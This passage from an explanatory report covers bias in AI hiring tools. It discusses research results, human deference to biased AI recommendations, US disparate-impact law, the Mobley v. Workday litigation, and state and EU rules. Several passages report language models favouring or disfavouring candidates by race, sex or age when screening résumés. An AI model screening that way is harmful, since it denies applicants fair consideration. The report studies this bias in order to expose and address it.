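GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.77, for Native American candidates compared with Asian candidates. The margin of error was 0.07, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. Comparing only the highest and lowest of seven groups also exaggerates the typical difference between groups. Between Black and White candidates, the ratio was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick.

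The Eightfold team attributes the gaps to bias inside the language models, but its data do not establish this. The team did not compare equally qualified candidates, so some of the gaps may reflect how well people's experience matched the jobs they chose. The accuracy comparison may also favour the company's product. If recruiters saw candidates' Match Scores before deciding whom to interview, the scores influenced the same outcomes that were used to measure their accuracy. The paper does not address this, and the team has a commercial interest in the result.

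The lower rates for Black candidates do not contradict the experiments in which models slightly favoured Black names. Those experiments changed only the name on each résumé. This comparison removed the names but left the résumés otherwise unchanged, so differences in experience or credentials could affect the rates.

### Does human review correct a biased model?

Vendors often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations in 1,526 scenarios. Names and memberships on the résumés signalled whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some scenarios included recommendations from a simulated AI that preferred one group.

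People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI preferred one group, people tended to prefer it too, in up to 90% of cases. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes.

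The 90% figure is the upper end of the results and comes from strongly biased recommendations. The participants also had little reason to disagree with the AI when candidates were similarly qualified, and no responsibility for a bad hire. Recruiters filling real vacancies might resist more. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites earlier research showing that when there are few applications, people shortlist 18% to 31% of the candidates whom software ranks in the bottom half.

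However, overriding some recommendations does not necessarily remove a bias. If a model favours one group by two percentage points, 98 of every 100 decisions may match an unbiased model's, and the other two will usually involve borderline candidates for whom either answer seems reasonable. A recruiter cannot see this pattern by reading one file at a time.

Recruiters may also never review the applicants the software rejects. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all.

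### How a claim works without intent

An applicant who cannot prove a motive can still bring a claim of adverse impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, such a claim has three stages:

1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a substantial difference between groups.
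2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less adverse impact.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, is easier on employers, who can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

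An applicant could lose a job because of a name and still have trouble winning a case. A court may find no intentional discrimination if nobody at the company wanted the name to affect the model's answer or knew that it did. The applicant's more promising claim is then adverse impact, which requires statistics on the whole applicant pool. Most of the name gaps in the experiments are too small to violate the four-fifths rule at the selection rates tested, although courts do not treat that rule as a strict limit.

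The type of claim also affects what the applicant can recover. Under Title VII, a court can award back pay and order changes in either kind of case, but it can award compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

Bias is much easier to prove when software was told to discriminate. In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, over software set to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The age limits were a fixed rule in the software, so the agency did not need to infer discrimination from a complex model's selection rates.

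### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in California federal court in February 2023. He said employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections arrived outside business hours and less than an hour after he applied.

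In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the adverse-impact claims continue. She found it plausible that an algorithm had rejected him for something other than his qualifications, given the number and speed of the rejections and his allegation that the software had learned from biased data. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding about the software.

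Workday had argued that it only supplies software and that its customers do the hiring. Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, it was plausible that the customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. An employer does not escape liability by delegating this work, and the agent theory makes the vendor a possible defendant too.

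The age claim has grown the most. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, a lawsuit that people with similar claims can choose to join. Workday had told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). This figure includes rejections by recruiters, so it does not show how many came from AI. Lin held that the applicants could share an injury even if their qualifications differed, because each had allegedly lost the chance "to compete on equal footing with other candidates".

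The court issued several more rulings in 2026:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Job applicants can bring adverse-impact claims under the ADEA |
| 29 May | Workday can keep the data from its bias tests confidential |
| 22 June | Claims under California's employment discrimination law can proceed |
| July | Workday cannot appeal the March ruling before the case ends |

The March ruling conflicts with decisions of two federal appeals courts, the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which held that the ADEA does not give applicants this kind of claim, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026). A trial court in Chicago or Miami would have to follow those decisions. Lin relied on an earlier decision from the California district and on the EEOC's long-standing interpretation of the law. Workday asked to appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California,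 but Lin refused because an appeal would not move the litigation forward, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. The disagreement matters for language models because all ten post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured younger applicants.

The June ruling could make vendors easier to sue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is also liable. The plaintiffs can use California law even if they live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

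Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim about indirect signs of disability. The complaint alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Similarly, experiments find that when names are removed, a model may still respond to other clues about the same characteristic. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

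The court will next decide who can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability that it says could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, arguing there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted or screened the overwhelming majority of them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

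If Workday wins, the applicants may have to sue individually, which few could afford to do against a large company. If it loses, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that the tools caused a difference.

The case does not settle who is liable when an employer uses a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. Workday sells software designed for recruiting, so the developer of such a model has a stronger argument than Workday that no employer delegated hiring to it. The employer, or a vendor that builds a screening product on the model, would be the more obvious defendant.

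### Who has the evidence?

Researchers can test a public language model with thousands of invented résumés, but a rejected applicant usually cannot test the version an employer used, with its prompt, settings and other applicants. The applicant may not know that software was involved. Wiessner (2026), a Reuters journalist, reports that experts attribute the small number of lawsuits partly to this lack of knowledge and to the complexity of suing over new technology.

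The Workday case shows how hard it can be to get the data even after suing. On 29 May, the judge denied the plaintiffs' request for the results of Workday's own bias tests, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not remove that protection.

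The plaintiffs also asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers. The judge found that Workday had no legal right to obtain these data on demand, so the court could not make it produce them. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. But the judge ordered Workday to hand over reports on the demographics of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

These limits affect the November arguments. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The matching outcomes are weak evidence in either direction, because most job applications fail however they are screened. A more useful test would compare the selection rates of older and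 younger applicants within each group of employers.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It directs the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also withdrawn guidance on AI in hiring. A year before the order, the EEOC (2024) had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

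The order binds federal agencies but not private plaintiffs or courts. Congress wrote adverse impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. A court provisionally approved the Workday collective action three weeks after the order. States can still enforce their own laws.

The EEOC's retreat has removed little AI litigation, since there was hardly any. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had never filed a lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the order. (Seyfarth, a law firm, evidently does not count the fixed age limits at iTutorGroup as AI.) The greater loss may be in investigations, because an agency can demand selection data from an employer before anyone sues, while an applicant must first file a case that survives dismissal. The evidence for uninstructed bias is mostly statistical, so the bias is harder to discover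 now that the agency has left this area.

### When the model favours a minority

Many recent models slightly favour women and applicants with Black names without being told to, so the person who loses a job to this bias may be a White man. Title VII protects him too, but until 2025 some federal courts also required plaintiffs from a majority group to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority.

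In June 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that courts can no longer require more evidence from majority-group plaintiffs, because Title VII protects every individual in the same way. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation.

*Ames* concerned intentional discrimination, so it does not settle how to prove a motive when a model made the choice. But it does mean that an employer cannot assume a gap in favour of a minority is legally safe. Under one prompt in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks, GPT-4o advanced Black candidates twice as often as White ones. An employer who knew of such a gap and kept the system because they liked the result would give plaintiffs evidence of intent.

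The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race or sex, even to correct a disparity. Changing a model to ignore names is easier to defend than adding points to one group's scores until the selection rates match.

### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor examine automated hiring tools every year. Employers must also publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure might help an applicant sue under another law. Audits need not cover age or disability.

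The law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research showing that letting employers decide this weakens compliance. The city's guidance also lets a vendor combine data from many employers, and its worked example appears to combine data from all of them. An auditor who followed that example could miss adverse impact because pooling can hide it, as it did in the pymetrics results.

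Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

California instead applies its existing discrimination law to automated decision systems, including those that an employer's agent runs, under regulations in force since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. This gives companies a reason to test, but a company that wants to use its tests as a defence will probably have to disclose them and give up the confidentiality that Workday secured.

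Colorado's law, passed in 2024, requires employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The legislature postponed its start from February 2026, and in March 2026 HR Dive still expected it to take effect at the end of June. Its requirements are less settled than California's because lawmakers have repeatedly revisited the law.

A Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest such provision in any state. Its practical effect may be modest, because blaming the software was already a poor defence for an employer that chose it.

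### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring systems without requiring anyone to prove harm first. It classifies systems as high-risk if they target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their training and test data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign trained staff to supervise the systems, keep the logs and tell candidates that they are using them. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

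The Act also covers general-purpose models, which American courts have yet to consider. A company that gives such a system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a résumé screener could therefore take on the heavier duties of a developer.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has reportedly postponed them to December 2027. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so technical standards and regulators will have to define how much difference between groups is acceptable.

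Until then, applicants in the EU can rely on older laws. Equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles adverse impact and does not require intent. Data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can be such a decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score that recruiters nearly always follow, even when a person formally makes the choice.
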